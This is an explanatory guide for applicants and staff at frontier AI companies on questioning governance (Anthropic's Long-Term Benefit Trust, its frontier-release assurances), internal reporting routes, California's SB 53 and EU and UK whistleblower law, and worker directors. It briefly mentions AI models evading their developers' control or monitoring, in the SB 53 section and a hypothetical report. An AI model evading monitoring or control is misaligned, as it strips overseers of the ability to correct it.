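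Current staff usually own stock in the company, and former staff may have a grievance or a contract that limits what they can say. It's worth asking at the start whether they are free to criticise the company, though some may be unable to answer. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a careers guide updated in 2024, notes that OpenAI's old exit agreements stopped people from criticising the company and from admitting that the agreements existed. Someone bound by one would have had to dodge the question, so if a former employee is evasive, it's worth asking someone else too.

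### Decide beforehand what would make you decline

This decision is best made before asking the first question, because it gets harder afterwards. 80,000 Hours describes two pressures on people who join. Pay at AI companies is often so high, and so weighted towards those who stay, that some employees don't leave when they think they should. Colleagues also change a newcomer's views, sometimes through good arguments and sometimes just through daily contact. An applicant with an offer already feels some of the pressure from pay.

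One Anthropic employee wrote down his limits before joining and added to them as new issues came up. He has published some of them. He would leave if he came to think the company was bad for the world on balance, if it abolished the Trust without a good replacement, or if he lost trust in its leaders' integrity. He would also leave over a severe or wilful violation of the company's responsible scaling policy, which sets out the precautions Anthropic will take as its models become more capable. He resolved not to count his pay, or the donations he had pledged, as a reason to stay.

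Few people are this careful, but another writer pointed out a weakness in the list. Anthropic had since revised the scaling policy substantially, following its own amendment procedure. If the company can change the policy whenever keeping it becomes too burdensome, it never has to violate the policy, and the employee would never reach his limit.

A limit works better when it names an event a stranger could recognise, such as "I'll decline if they won't show me the exit agreement" or "I'll decline if nobody can tell me who could stop a release." Applicants should also write down what answer would satisfy them, since otherwise they can keep finding reasons to be suspicious or reassured.

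80,000 Hours advises against making the hope of improving a company from inside a main reason to take a job there, so that hope is a weak reason to accept a poor answer. It thinks employees can help act as a company's conscience, especially at a small one, but that internal complaints and resignations probably make no difference in many cases. It also says that most jobs at these companies mainly speed up the development of powerful AI, whatever the employee intends. The applicant's role therefore matters as well as the company's governance, and someone joining a safety team may reasonably accept weaker answers than someone joining to train larger models.

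### Can stockholders override Anthropic's Trust?

An applicant to Anthropic will soon read that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors. The applicant can ask whether stockholders could change or abolish the Trust if it blocked something they wanted.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the Trust's designers, describes a safeguard that a supermajority of stockholders could use against the trustees. The required supermajority would grow over time, because the designers expected commitment to matter more as the technology became more powerful. Anthropic didn't publish the percentage.

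The researcher who had written to the companies thought this omission was serious because, without the percentage and a list of voting stockholders, outsiders couldn't tell whether the Trust had any real power. For all the public knew, Amazon and Google could abolish it whenever they liked. They might not need to, since trustees who know that investors can remove them have a reason not to annoy investors. Anthropic's general counsel at the time said that neither company held voting shares, so neither would count towards the supermajority. That addressed the most alarming possibility but left open who did hold the votes.

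A second worry was that a clause allowing long-standing stockholders to "enforce" the Trust sounded like another way to control it. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the researcher partly withdrew this objection after someone independent explained that the clause was normal under Delaware law and mattered only if the Trust broke its own rules. The researcher hadn't verified this explanation.

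The Anthropic employee with the list of limits has also defended the Trust. He had spent about a decade on nonprofit boards and related committees, and complained that almost nobody in these debates understood how such structures normally work. He said it was false that Anthropic's leaders controlled board appointments. The Trust could choose a majority of the board, he said, and nobody could take away that right without its approval, except through some extremely difficult amendments. He added that the trustees received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release, and that the company consulted them on changes to the scaling policy.

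His opponent in that exchange accepted that the Trust had strong legal powers, but doubted that the trustees used them. They had other jobs, and from outside they seemed to lack AI safety expertise and to leave seats empty for long periods. According to other critics, two of the original five trustees had that expertise, but both had left by April 2024. One was Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of OpenAI's Foundation. After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz also thought the Trust still looked like a good governance body, not an AI safety body.

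An applicant can turn the opponent's proposed remedies into good questions. Does the Trust employ anyone full-time? Does a safety researcher report directly to the trustees, in a job that Anthropic can't take away? Has the chief executive told staff that he wouldn't manoeuvre against the board if it tried to remove him?

Fried, the Harvard professor, disagrees with the critics of the supermajority clause. In a June 2026 paper, he and Idan Reiter treated the investors' power to end the Trust, which Gioino calls a "kill switch", as a strength. Fried expects trustees to back off when investors strongly object, as the critics feared, but he thinks the arrangement would be unworkable otherwise.

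His cautionary example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it let a self-perpetuating group of independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 they announced that they wouldn't renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months. Unilever then gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. The case suggests that a determined owner may be able to bypass directors even if it can't remove them.

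By October 2026, loops had found nothing in Anthropic's certificate that let stockholders overrule the Trust. The only relevant provision allowed the Trust's share to be converted into ordinary stock, which required the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock. Any such power therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might have restricted the Trust's choice of directors. Later that month, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the Trust as opaque but reported that it could stop company decisions.

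The stock offering changed who could override the Trust. If the supermajority is a share of the general vote, investors can't reach it without the founders, because the founders' single share carries more votes than all the investors' shares combined. The original fear that big outside investors could abolish the Trust by themselves now looks mostly out of date.

But if Mowshowitz is right that the founders, who run Anthropic, and the employees can together overrule the Trust, then the answer is yes, some stockholders can override it. An applicant who takes the job would become one of them, as a holder of Class E stock. If the founders need the employees' votes, the employees can protect the Trust by withholding them, which would give them far more power than asking questions does.

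An applicant can ask, "What share of employee votes would it take to change or end the Trust, is the ballot secret, and which clause sets this out?" A good reply gives the percentage and the clause. A reply such as "The Trust is independent and elects a majority of our board" does not answer the question.

### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Some of the assurances that matter most to applicants are never written into a legal document. Several people who spoke to Anthropic's leaders in its early years came away believing that the company wouldn't release a model more capable than the best one already on the market. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, understood this as a commitment. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, discussed the company's plans with Amodei in October 2022 and came away with the impression that Anthropic would build leading models for safety research but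 release only second-best ones, and would wait for a rival to move first. The critic who wrote the November 2025 questions says the company's leaders told prospective employees the same thing.

Anthropic's first releases fitted this account, since Claude 2 was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. But in March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as an advance on the frontier. Its newer models have routinely been advances too. When someone raised this with several employees at a social event, some replied that it had never been an explicit commitment and was closer to a description of the company's priorities a couple of years earlier.

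Anthropic's published statements at the time were less firm than what these listeners remembered. It wrote that it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research, releasing Claude only once the gap with other public models had narrowed. It also argued that serious safety research needs large models. A reader could take this as a policy of staying behind or as a cautious description of a plan to catch up.

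One participant in the dispute listed possible explanations. Moskovitz and Gwern may have read too much into what Amodei said, or he may have worded it badly. He may have meant it and later changed his mind, in which case the company should have said so openly. Less charitably, he may have chosen open-ended words to reassure people whose support he needed, or lied to them, or deceived himself. The participant thought that even careless wording was a serious fault in someone raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology. The researcher who had objected to the November critique was more forgiving. He argued that leaders of AI companies sometimes need to change their minds, and that they have so much to handle that even trustworthy ones will get a few things wrong.

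A simple misunderstanding is less likely when two people formed the same detailed impression. But Gwern spoke up only after Moskovitz had, and knowing what someone else remembers can change one's own memory. Neither account rests on an email or a policy document. The evidence suggests that Amodei left important supporters with a belief that the company later acted against, but it doesn't show what he intended.

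Moskovitz could have ruled out several of these explanations by emailing Amodei in 2022: "I understood that Anthropic won't release a model better than the best public one. Is that a policy, who can change it, and would you tell me if they did?" If Amodei had replied that it was the current strategy and might change, nobody would have had grounds to feel misled. If he had called it a policy, Moskovitz could have shown the email in 2024.

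The episode also shows that feeling reassured is a poor guide. Anthropic employees have described meetings where staff asked Amodei hard questions and found his answers compelling. That counts in his favour, and many chief executives wouldn't do it. But Moskovitz and Gwern presumably found him compelling too, and an employee who leaves such a meeting satisfied should still be able to write down what Amodei committed the company to.

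Anyone applying now can start from the S-1 instead. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic makes clear there that it will slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also reads the company as expecting to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. Applicants who want an employer that will hold back while others race ahead can therefore see in writing that Anthropic won't.

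## How a question reaches executives and directors

A recruiter who answers an applicant's question about the board can't change the board, and usually the applicant's future manager can't either. To affect what the company does, the question has to get from them to an executive or a director. Employees have more ways than applicants to reach executives and directors, and since January 2026 California law has required some AI companies to share certain warnings from staff with their directors every quarter. But few of these routes suit a question about the mission.

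### What happens to an applicant's question

No AI company appears to have published an account of what it does with applicants' questions, so most of what follows is inferred from how large companies hire.

A recruiter's notes cover the candidate's skills, rival offers, expected pay and possible start date. A question about who can dismiss the chief executive doesn't obviously belong there unless the recruiter thinks the candidate might turn down the job over it. In that case the recruiter will look for someone who can reassure the candidate, probably the hiring manager. The manager answers as well as possible and tells the recruiter whether the candidate now seems likely to sign. Neither has any reason to tell a director what the candidate asked.

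Only the most sought-after candidates are likely to get further. In 2025, for example, the Wall Street Journal reported that Mark Zuckerberg was writing personally to AI researchers he wanted for Meta. An executive who closes an offer hears the question first-hand and may have the power to act on it. But the executive also wants the candidate to accept quickly, and is hearing one person's worry during a negotiation about money.

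Some evidence suggests that the reasons get lost even when the numbers are recorded. The 2021 Facebook memo recorded exactly how many senior engineers had accepted offers, but its author couldn't explain why the acceptance rate had fallen. Candidates probably make this worse by giving a polite excuse, such as pay or location, when they decline.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 candidates ask about safety oversight in a year. Recruiters mention one question in three to a hiring manager, and managers mention one in three of those to an executive. The executives then hear ten questions between them, months apart, and could easily take each for one candidate's quirk. They would learn far more from a single line in a recruiter's spreadsheet showing that 90 candidates had asked about safety oversight.

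Even a company that counts these questions may decide that it only needs to word its answer better. Recruiters will then ask the communications staff to rewrite the answer, and the people who could change the facts it describes, such as the general counsel or the board, may never learn that anyone asked.

Applicants can slightly improve the odds that their concerns reach executives or directors by putting them in writing. "I'm declining because nobody could tell me who is able to stop a release" is hard to record as a refusal over pay. They can also ask the recruiter to forward the question to whoever is responsible for the safety policy, and to say who that is. Asking in public may work better. The researcher who wrote to several AI companies in 2024 got useful corrections from an Anthropic employee only after he published his questions, though that is a single case and he wasn't applying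 for a job.

### An employee's options

Employees can choose who hears their questions. The table shows what they can normally expect from each route. It describes common practice, which varies by company, though California law sets some rules for the reporting channel.

| Route | Who hears the question | Must anyone answer? | Is there a record? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company meeting | Executives and everyone present | No, though silence is awkward | Only if someone records it or takes notes |
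| Internal chat | Anyone in the channel | No | Yes, but the company controls it |
| Manager | One person | No | Only if one of them writes it down |
| Petition | Executives, and often the press | No | The text and the signatures |
| Internal reporting channel | Investigators, and in some cases directors | Sometimes, by law | Yes |
| Direct contact with a director | That director | No | Only if it is in writing |

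A meeting puts pressure on an executive because colleagues can hear a bad answer. In May 2026, OpenAI staff pressed Chris Lehane, the company's global affairs chief, about OpenAI's links to a political fund, and a public statement followed shortly afterwards, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Chat leaves a better record than a meeting, and outsiders sometimes get to read it. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), for example, drew on internal messages about political donations.

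Most questions go to a manager, who can settle a small one immediately. A question about a release has to pass up through several people, each of whom summarises it for the next. "We launched before the bioweapons test had finished" can turn into "the team had some concerns about timing" without anyone meaning to mislead. An employee can guard against this by writing two or three sentences and asking the manager to forward them unchanged.

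A petition reaches executives without passing through a chain of summaries, and it shows them how many people agree. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from three former safety researchers (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), reports that 394 OpenAI employees signed one petition on the pace of development. But a petition has to fit everyone's worries into one text, and executives can reply with a general statement or not at all.

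Some employees deal with directors as part of their work. Mikita Balesni, one of the letter's three signatories, was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' written reasoning intelligible to the people monitoring the models. According to the letter, he discussed this with board members and senior executives while also checking in with his own managers. Few employees have projects that involve directors, and this contact did not prevent Balesni's dismissal. OpenAI dismissed all three researchers in the autumn of 2026. The company says they mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute.

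OpenAI staff may also be able to talk to outside assessors. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would begin assessing its models and safeguards on site. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* have headings for discussions with employees and resolving disputes. An assessor who hears the same worry from several researchers could raise it without naming any of them. Staff would need to know in advance what they may tell an assessor. The dismissed researchers complained of this kind of uncertainty and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations.

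### OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council

The three researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council because they said these bodies "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". The Safety and Security Committee is the board committee with the final say on releases. The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI staff who review a model's risks and safeguards and make recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject.

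Much less is known about the Mission Advisory Council. Its name suggests that it is the place to send questions about the mission, and the letter is good evidence that well-informed staff thought it worth writing to. But no public document appears to list its members, explain how employees can reach it, or state whether it can do more than advise. Until OpenAI publishes one, applicants and staff have no public basis for assuming that the council can overrule anybody. They can ask who appoints its members, whether it replies to staff in writing, and when its advice last changed a decision.

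OpenAI set up a mission alignment team with a similar role in 2024 to promote the company's stated mission, then disbanded it and moved the team's seven employees elsewhere, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

The Safety and Security Committee is easier to identify and has real power, but it has no obvious public way for staff to contact it either. In his statement on joining the committee, Christiano described its task as overseeing how OpenAI manages risk and didn't mention how an employee might reach it. An employee can still email a director, who decides whether to reply and whether to show the email to the chief executive.

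### What California requires

Ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal conduct. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that this was little use to the 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed an open letter about AI risks in June 2024, because the dangers they feared weren't yet illegal.

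The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) partly closes this gap. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties. These thresholds can leave out a well-known company. In late January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. An applicant to any other company can ask whether it considers itself bound by the law.

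SB 53 gives its strongest rights to a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A frontier developer may not punish such an employee for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent the report. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists but doesn't need to identify a law the developer broke.

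The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident has to threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model also has to be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. LawAI points out that a cyberattack doesn't count, however large, if a person directs the model to carry it out. New York's whistleblower law, by contrast, covers a threat of significant harm to even one person.

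Nobody yet knows how many employees SB 53 covers in this way. LawAI thinks most people whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify, and that a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, since stolen model weights can lead to a critical safety incident. A strict reading might include only the few people who handle catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide, and an engineer with a worrying test result can't wait for a ruling. It makes sense for employees to ask their employer in writing, before any trouble starts, whether they are covered. The company already has to notify covered employees of their rights.

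Under California's SB 53, a covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The law doesn't list journalists or expressly protect going public, even when the danger is imminent.

Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. This is the only route in the table where the law requires an answer. The company must send the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses of wrongdoing.

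Suppose a researcher reports on 3 April that a model can evade its monitoring system. The company has to tell the researcher how its investigation stands by early May. If the directors received their last batch of reports on 1 April, they may not see this one until the end of June, and the company could release the model before then. Once they have the report, they can't say that nobody told them. The law doesn't require them to discuss it or reply to it, and doesn't specify whether they must see the researcher's own words, but the researcher can ask the company to pass on the full text.

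Anonymous reporters may also be identifiable. If only the twelve people on a safety team can use the channel, the company can probably guess who wrote a report about that team's test, and LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they need reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. This part of the law therefore might not protect an employee who reports an honest hunch and is identified.

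If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company has to produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The court can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. These provisions are likely to worry a company more than the state's fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

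Employees outside the safety teams have some protection too. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reasonably believes the company has broken the law, and SB 53 has added to the violations they can report. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. A designer or salesperson who notices that the company has skipped a test its framework requires can therefore report this to the attorney general under the general law.

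Amendments to the bill removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, so the change left out some of the people most likely to see it.

It is unclear what the attorney general would do with a warning. LawAI found no clear mandate for the office to step in when nobody has broken the law, and no federal authority with established responsibility for such risks. The warning would reach someone outside the company who might have no power to act on it.

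### Europe, and the bill in Congress

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*) applies the EU's existing whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive has covered such reports since August 2026, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that explains the Act, some member states haven't fully put the directive into national law. The directive protects contractors and suppliers as well as employees. People can also report breaches to the European Commission's AI Office, which opened a form for this on 24 November 2025, according to the training company AI CERTs.

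The directive has stricter rules than SB 53 on replying to reports. An employer with at least 50 workers generally has to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. The directive also protects people who go public in some circumstances, for example when they reasonably believe the breach may pose an imminent danger to the public. But the report has to concern a breach of EU law, so the directive doesn't cover a danger that the AI Act leaves unregulated.

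Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, outside the EU. British law protects workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety if they reasonably believe that the danger exists and that reporting it is in the public interest. The law doesn't set a minimum number of deaths that the danger must threaten.

In the United States, the proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect employees and independent contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations, whether inside the company or to regulators, the Justice Department or Congress, according to PolicySoup's summary of the bill. Senators from both parties introduced it in May 2025, and in July 2026 it was still in the Senate's Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve the available protections.

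The bill would protect people nationwide and would cover contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that it could miss outside evaluators whom a company hires to test its models and employees who report violations of state AI laws.

Congress could also weaken California's SB 53. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft federal bill from June that would override state AI laws for three years. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so the effect on its reporting channel would depend on the bill's final wording.

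### Applicants, and questions about the mission

Most of these laws do very little for applicants. SB 53 protects only employees, and the federal bill would add only contractors. British whistleblowing law doesn't protect job applicants outside the health service, but the EU directive covers people who learn of a breach during recruitment. An applicant in Paris who learns from an interviewer that the company ignores its duties under the AI Act could report this with legal protection. An applicant in San Francisco who hears that the company ignores its duties under SB 53 can write to the attorney general, like anyone else, but SB 53 wouldn't stop the company from withdrawing the offer.

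These statutes don't cover questions about the mission unless they also concern a danger or a breach of the law. For example, an OpenAI employee might want to know why the company isn't preparing to help a rival that is close to building AGI, as its charter promises in some circumstances. No statute requires the company to answer, because the charter isn't a law and the employee isn't reporting a danger. The employee would do better to ask at a company meeting or write to a director.

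"Are we still putting safety first?" is a matter of opinion, but sometimes an employee can honestly ask a narrower, factual question that has legal weight, such as "Did we complete the tests in our published framework before this release?" If the answer is no, the company may have broken California law.

SB 53 could apply to what a recruiter tells an applicant. It forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless they make them in good faith and on reasonable grounds, and its wording isn't limited to published documents. A recruiter who knowingly invents an independent safety review might therefore put the company in breach, though no court appears to have ruled on such a case. A vague claim about the company's mission, such as "The mission is in our DNA", wouldn't breach this rule.

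### What the companies promise in their own policies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reporting policies before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024 and published its Raising Concerns Policy later that year. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, lets any employee use that policy to report a possible breach of the framework or a concern about how the company is applying it. OpenAI commits in the framework to track and investigate these reports and to correct any problems it finds.

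Anthropic was more specific about how concerns would reach directors. It promised staff, in the October 2024 version of its responsible scaling policy, an anonymous way to report breaches to the executive in charge of the policy, who would regularly tell the board about substantial breaches and overall trends. Complaints about that executive could go to one or more directors instead. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses in a way that discouraged employees, former employees or candidates from raising safety concerns publicly. Such policies seldom cover candidates. Anthropic has since rewritten the scaling policy, so applicants should check whether the current version still makes these promises.

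Google DeepMind's staff come under Google's company-wide code of conduct, which forbids retaliation and offers a helpline. The code ends with an instruction to employees not to be evil and to speak up if they see something they think isn't right. This is broader than a policy about safety tests, so a question about the mission would at least fit its spirit. But a report from an AI researcher enters the same system as complaints about expenses and harassment, and the people who sort through these reports may not recognize a dangerous test result.

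OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies mainly cover breaches of the companies' own rules. An employee who thinks the company is following a bad rule, or that it has weakened a good one, has no breach to report.

### Giving staff a place in the boardroom

Employees who think their directors have betrayed the company's purpose can rarely take them to court. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of companies that adopt AI rather than develop it, finds that employees' ability to enforce directors' duties is "exceptionally limited" in the countries it compares, which include Britain, Canada and India. Some countries have instead tried to bring employees' views into the boardroom.

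The UK Corporate Governance Code gives listed companies three ways for boards to hear from staff: appoint a director from the workforce, set up a formal workforce advisory panel, or give a non-executive director the job of listening to staff. A company can use another arrangement if it explains why that arrangement works. Under the code, companies should also give staff a confidential way to raise concerns, anonymously if they wish, and boards should review the reports. The code doesn't bind OpenAI, Anthropic or Alphabet, since none of them has its main listing in London.

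Under any of the three options, employees have a channel for raising a question about purpose, even if it concerns no danger or breach. Researchers at Royal Holloway, University of London, examined large listed companies for the British regulator in 2021. They found that the most popular choice was the designated non-executive, an existing director who listens to employees, and that very few companies had appointed a worker director, which would have given employees a vote.

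Germany makes the vote compulsory in its larger companies. A German stock corporation has a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the managers. Employee representatives hold a third of the supervisory board's seats in most companies with more than 500 employees, and half in those with more than 2,000. Shareholders can still outvote employees, because the chair has a second vote to break a tie and shareholders can choose the chair if the two sides disagree.

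A worker director's right to information may matter more to an employee with a question than the director's vote. A single member of a German supervisory board can require the managers to report to the board on the company's affairs. If an AI company worked this way, a researcher could take a question about a release to an elected worker director, who could require the executives to answer it in front of the other directors. The researcher might never hear the answer, though, because worker directors have to keep the board's secrets.

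In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) used a change in German law to test whether worker directors change what companies decide. Stock corporations founded before August 1994 had to keep giving a third of their supervisory board seats to workers, while those founded later with fewer than 500 employees did not. Comparing companies founded shortly before and after the change, the economists found that worker directors had no effect on wages or on labour's share of income. Companies with worker directors invested as much as the others or more, contrary to the old fear that they would deter investors.

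Finland gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation in 1991. In *Voice at Work* (2021), Harju, Jäger and Schoefer found that the right didn't reduce quitting, although Hirschman's theory suggests that employees with more voice should leave less often. Job quality improved slightly at most. In interviews and surveys, the people involved described representation mainly as a way of sharing information, not as a source of power for workers.

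Decisions about pay and investment are very different from a decision to release a dangerous model. Scholz and Vitols (2019) studied a slightly closer case and found that German companies with stronger worker representation were more likely to adopt concrete social commitments, such as targets for cutting pollution. This is a correlation, and companies already inclined to make such commitments may also have been more open to worker directors.

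In most of the German and Finnish experiments, worker representatives held a minority of board seats, so it isn't surprising that they seldom changed the outcome. The experiments suggest that a worker director at an AI company would be better at finding out what executives were planning than at stopping it. Even worker directors with enough votes to stop a release might not want to, because the employees who elected them often own a lot of company stock and could lose money if the company delayed its next model.

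## How to tell whether asking changed a decision

An employee whose question reaches a director can usually see only that somebody replied or that a policy page changed. Neither is good evidence that the company is acting differently because of the question.

### Four levels of effect

In this invented example, staff ask a company to drop the non-disparagement clauses in its exit agreements, which forbid employees to criticise it. The table grades what the company might do afterwards.

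| Level | What the company does | Who can undo it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. An answer | The general counsel explains the clause at a staff meeting | Nobody needs to, since nothing has changed |
| 2. New wording | The careers page says the company welcomes criticism | Whoever edits the page |
| 3. A changed decision | The company leaves the clause out of new exit agreements | Management, at any time |
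| 4. A changed binding commitment | The company signs releases that former employees can enforce in court | The company, but only if the former employees agree |

The levels rank effects by how hard they are to reverse, not by how much they matter. Delaying a dangerous release by a month is only level 3, but it could do more good than an enforceable promise about exit agreements.

People can easily mistake the first two levels for the last two, because answers and new wording arrive quickly and in public, while a changed decision may leave no trace outside the company. Promises cause the most confusion because they are only new wording until the company keeps them. *No Simple Fix* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) gives the example of Starbucks, which promised to stop making the same staff close a shop late at night and reopen it early the next morning. Later reporting found that Starbucks never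 followed through, but journalists rarely go back to check.

New wording can still be useful. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 303 people in product-management roles who use generative AI at work, mostly outside the technology industry. Respondents whose employers had principles for responsible AI were more likely to report all eight careful practices in the survey, including testing for bias and asking about a model's limitations. But the survey can't show that the principles caused the practices, since careful companies may also be more likely to write principles. One product manager the researchers interviewed saw a "void" between companies' mission statements and their conduct.

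### Six questions to ask about any case

1. What had the company decided before anyone objected? If it had signed no contract and set no date, there may have been nothing to reverse.
2. What exactly did staff ask for? If the request was vague, almost any response can pass for success.
3. What did the company do next, and at which of the four levels?
4. Who else wanted the same thing? Regulators, journalists, customers and rivals may all have been pushing at once.
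5. What do insiders say caused the change? The best witness was in the room and has nothing to gain from the answer. Executives like to credit their own judgement, and organisers like to credit the petition.
6. Did the change last? It's worth checking a year later, and again after a change of leadership or a large new contract.

Some well-known successes look weaker after these questions. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) includes one example, in which 2,843 technology workers pledged not to help build a registry of Muslims in the United States. The paper counts the pledge as a success. Several large companies then said they wouldn't build a registry either, and the Trump administration didn't pursue the idea. But the administration had only floated a registry, so the companies were mostly ruling out work that nobody had yet given them.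 The administration may also have dropped the idea for other reasons.

The fourth question matters most when many people object at once. In June 2020, about 250 Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel its contract with the Seattle police. Microsoft ignored that request but soon suspended sales of facial surveillance technology. The employees may have contributed to the suspension, but their influence is hard to separate from other pressures. By then, according to Boag and colleagues, researchers and civil rights groups had been campaigning against the technology for years, millions of people were protesting over the murder of George Floyd, and IBM and Amazon were pulling back too.

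### How much a reversal proves

Suppose that staff object to a decision and the company reverses it. Before hearing the outcome, an observer thinks there is a 0.5 probability that staff pressure mattered, meaning that executives gave it real weight. The observer also thinks a reversal has a probability of 0.6 if the pressure mattered and 0.3 if it didn't. These numbers are invented, but Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what follows from them:

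(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.67

Suppose there are 100 such disputes. Staff pressure matters in 50 of them, and the company reverses its decision in 30 of those. It also reverses its decision in 15 of the other 50. Two-thirds of the reversals, 30 out of 45, therefore come from disputes where staff pressure mattered.

With a public backlash so strong that the company will probably reverse whatever its staff say, the probability of a reversal rises to 0.9 if staff pressure mattered and 0.8 if it didn't. The 100 disputes then produce 45 reversals where staff pressure mattered and 40 where it didn't, so an observer who sees a reversal should put the probability that staff pressure mattered at 45 out of 85, or 0.53. The observer started at 0.5 and has learned almost nothing. A reversal is strong evidence that staff pressure mattered only when it would have been unlikely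 without that pressure.

Even 0.67 overstates how often staff pressure changed the decision, because executives can give it weight and still do what they would have done anyway. In the first example, the company would have reversed 15 of the 30 decisions without any pressure, assuming that pressure never makes executives more resistant. Staff therefore changed the outcome in only 15 of the 45 reversals, or one in three. With the backlash, they changed it in 5 of 85, or about 6%.

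Good testimony can be stronger evidence than the reversal itself. Suppose an executive credited the petition in a private note at the time, and such a note is four times as likely when the pressure mattered as when it didn't. The probability that the pressure mattered then rises from 0.67 to 0.89. Even in the backlash example, the note would raise it from 0.53 to 0.82.

A company's refusal to change its decision is evidence too. In the first example, a refusal would lower the probability that staff pressure mattered from 0.5 to 0.36. Anyone who collects only reversals will miss this evidence.

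### What happens when engineers raise concerns

For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed software engineers about any ethical concerns they'd had with their work. They received 115 responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Only one interviewee was working for a very large technology company.

Narrower concerns were easier to resolve. When one engineer reported a possible fault in safety software for cranes, his employer investigated at once and traced the problem to a data-entry error. Another engineer, at a payday lender, thought it pointless to object to the business itself, because he would in effect have been asking the founders to close the company. Many questions about an AI company's mission are closer to the payday lender case.

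Threats to leave had mixed results. An engineer working on hospital software refused to help rush out an update that he thought would endanger patients, and told his manager to write him up or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether it needed the update. Some engineers who resigned found that the company hired someone else, while one contractor heard that the client had cancelled the project after he left.

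Employees who persuade managers with business reasons make their influence harder to prove. One researcher worried that his team's facial recognition project, which identified people in pictures, would be useful for surveillance. He persuaded his managers to build something that only checks whether two pictures show the same person, partly by arguing that the team was too short-staffed for the original plan. Anyone reading the company's records might see only a staffing decision.

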